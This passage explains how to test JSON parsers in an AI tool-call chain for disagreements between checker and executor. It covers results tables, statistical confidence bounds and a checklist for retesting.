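Automated tools can also build new inputs from old ones, keeping any that make the parsers run new code. Möller and colleagues started such a search from 566 existing test files. After about ten minutes, the search had stopped reaching new code in individual parsers, but it kept finding new combinations of behaviour across parsers. A test that stops when individual parsers no longer run new code may therefore miss some of these combinations.

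### Reading a results table

Suppose a developer tests three components with the `delete_files` tool, whose `keep_signed` field is true by default. The gateway fills in defaults and keeps the first copy of a repeated name. The tool server does not fill in defaults and keeps the last copy. The third, a strict parser, requires every field. Each cell shows `keep_signed` and then `limit`.

| Input | Gateway | Tool server | Strict parser |
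|---|---|---|---|
| Complete call | true, 10 | true, 10 | true, 10 |
| Same call, fields reordered | true, 10 | true, 10 | true, 10 |
| `keep_signed` missing | true, 10 | false, 10 | rejected |
| `keep_signed` twice, true then false | true, 10 | false, 10 | rejected |
| `limit` written as `10.0` | true, 10 | rejected | true, 10 |

Counting the results by pair gives a second table. If both components reject an input, that counts as agreement.

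| Pair | Agreement | Different values | Accepted by only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and tool server | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gateway and strict parser | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Tool server and strict parser | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The gateway and the tool server can't be paired as checker and executor, in either order. In two cases the gateway would approve a call that it reads as keeping the signed files, and the tool server would delete them. One such case is enough to rule out the pair, even if the two programs agree on the other 9,999 inputs.

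Both pairs that include the strict parser pass on these five inputs. If the strict parser is the checker, it rejects some calls that the executor would have run, and the model has to write them again. If the tool server is the executor, it also rejects the approved call with `10.0`, which is inconvenient but doesn't delete anything.

Either the checker or the executor can safely accept a call that the other rejects, provided two conditions hold. When the checker rejects a call, no other program may repair it or run it anyway. When the executor rejects a call, it must do so before carrying out any part of it.

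Two programs can contradict each other even if neither contradicts a third. The gateway and the tool server contradict each other, although neither ever contradicts the strict parser. A developer who tests only neighbouring components in a chain can miss such a contradiction.

The strict parser can still repair the chain if it runs before the other two and forwards only the calls it accepts. It would block both inputs on which the gateway and the tool server differ. For every test input it accepts, each of the other two either reads the same values or rejects the call. This might not hold for untested inputs, since the strict parser could accept a call that the others read differently.

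A large test can produce thousands of disagreements, so it helps to shorten each input to the part that causes the disagreement and then group the results by cause. Möller and colleagues sorted their 29,266 inputs into eight classes. *CornerCase* (2026) gives small batches of disagreements to a language model, which comments on each one and scores from 0 to 10 how likely the disagreement is to be a real bug or a meaningful inconsistency.

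Such scores can help testers decide what to read first, but are not grounds for ignoring the rest. Testers of web software usually set aside differences that the standard allows. Between a checker and an executor, those differences can be the worst, since the JSON standard allows two parsers to keep different copies of a repeated name.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the checker and the executor agree on 10,000 independent inputs. If they disagree on a fraction p of all such inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in the test is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

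p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 percent.

The developer can therefore state, with 95 percent confidence, that the two programs disagree on less than about 0.03 percent of inputs of this kind. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs tested. In a system with a million calls a month, it could still mean up to about 300 disagreements a month. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about 3 million test inputs without a disagreement.

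The inputs also have to be independent. If 10,000 recorded calls come from 50 scripts that repeat the same few requests, the developer may learn little more from them than from 50 inputs, for which the bound is 5.8 percent. Drawing calls at random from many users and days helps.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Brubaker and colleagues found an error in the GnuTLS library that none of their 243,246 real certificates triggered. If those certificates had been a random sample, the formula would have put the error's rate among real certificates below about 1 in 80,000. But an attacker could have deliberately made a certificate that triggered the error every time.

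If a test on production tool calls finds no mismatches, that is good evidence that ordinary use will rarely cause one, but it doesn't limit the mismatch rate for calls designed to cause one. Testing with generated and altered inputs can find some of those calls, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist. Where a mismatch would have serious consequences, the two programs need to share a single parse, and the test then checks that the developer has built it correctly.

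### Checklist for acceptance and retesting

Before a system goes live, the developer should be able to confirm each of these points:

- A traced call has passed through every component on the list and no others.
- The test record gives the version and settings of each component, or the test date for a hosted one.
- The tests ran the deployed code, with only the tool's action replaced.
- The test detects a disagreement that the developer has planted on purpose.
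- The checker and the executor never returned different values for the same input.
- After the checker rejected a call, nothing ran it. After the executor rejected one, nothing had changed.
- Every component that rewrites calls passed the round-trip test, and the next component read the same values.
- The inputs included generated calls, altered calls, both kinds of conformance suite and recorded calls.
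- Any claim about the rate of disagreement states how many independent inputs support it and where they came from.

A passed test covers the versions and calls that were current at the time. When a component changes later, developers can also compare it with its previous version, as `jsonsplit` does for Go's JSON libraries. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes the same practice at Google. If the new version reads any call differently, the other components may have to change too.

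| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Parsing library, SDK or framework | The old version against the new one, then every pair that includes the component |
| Model | Newly recorded calls through the whole chain, because the old sample no longer represents what the model writes |
| Chat template or tool parser | Whether the server finds each call and its exact end, including in streamed replies, and then the recorded calls |
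| Tool schema | Missing, extra and `null` fields, and values on both sides of every limit |
| Settings, gateway or route | The trace of one call, then every pair on the new route |
| Hosted API, with no announced change | A short fixed set of calls on a regular schedule |

Each disagreement that a test or an incident reveals should stay in the collection permanently, along with a few variations. McKeeman recommends turning a reported bug into a pattern that generates many similar tests, since other bugs may lie nearby.
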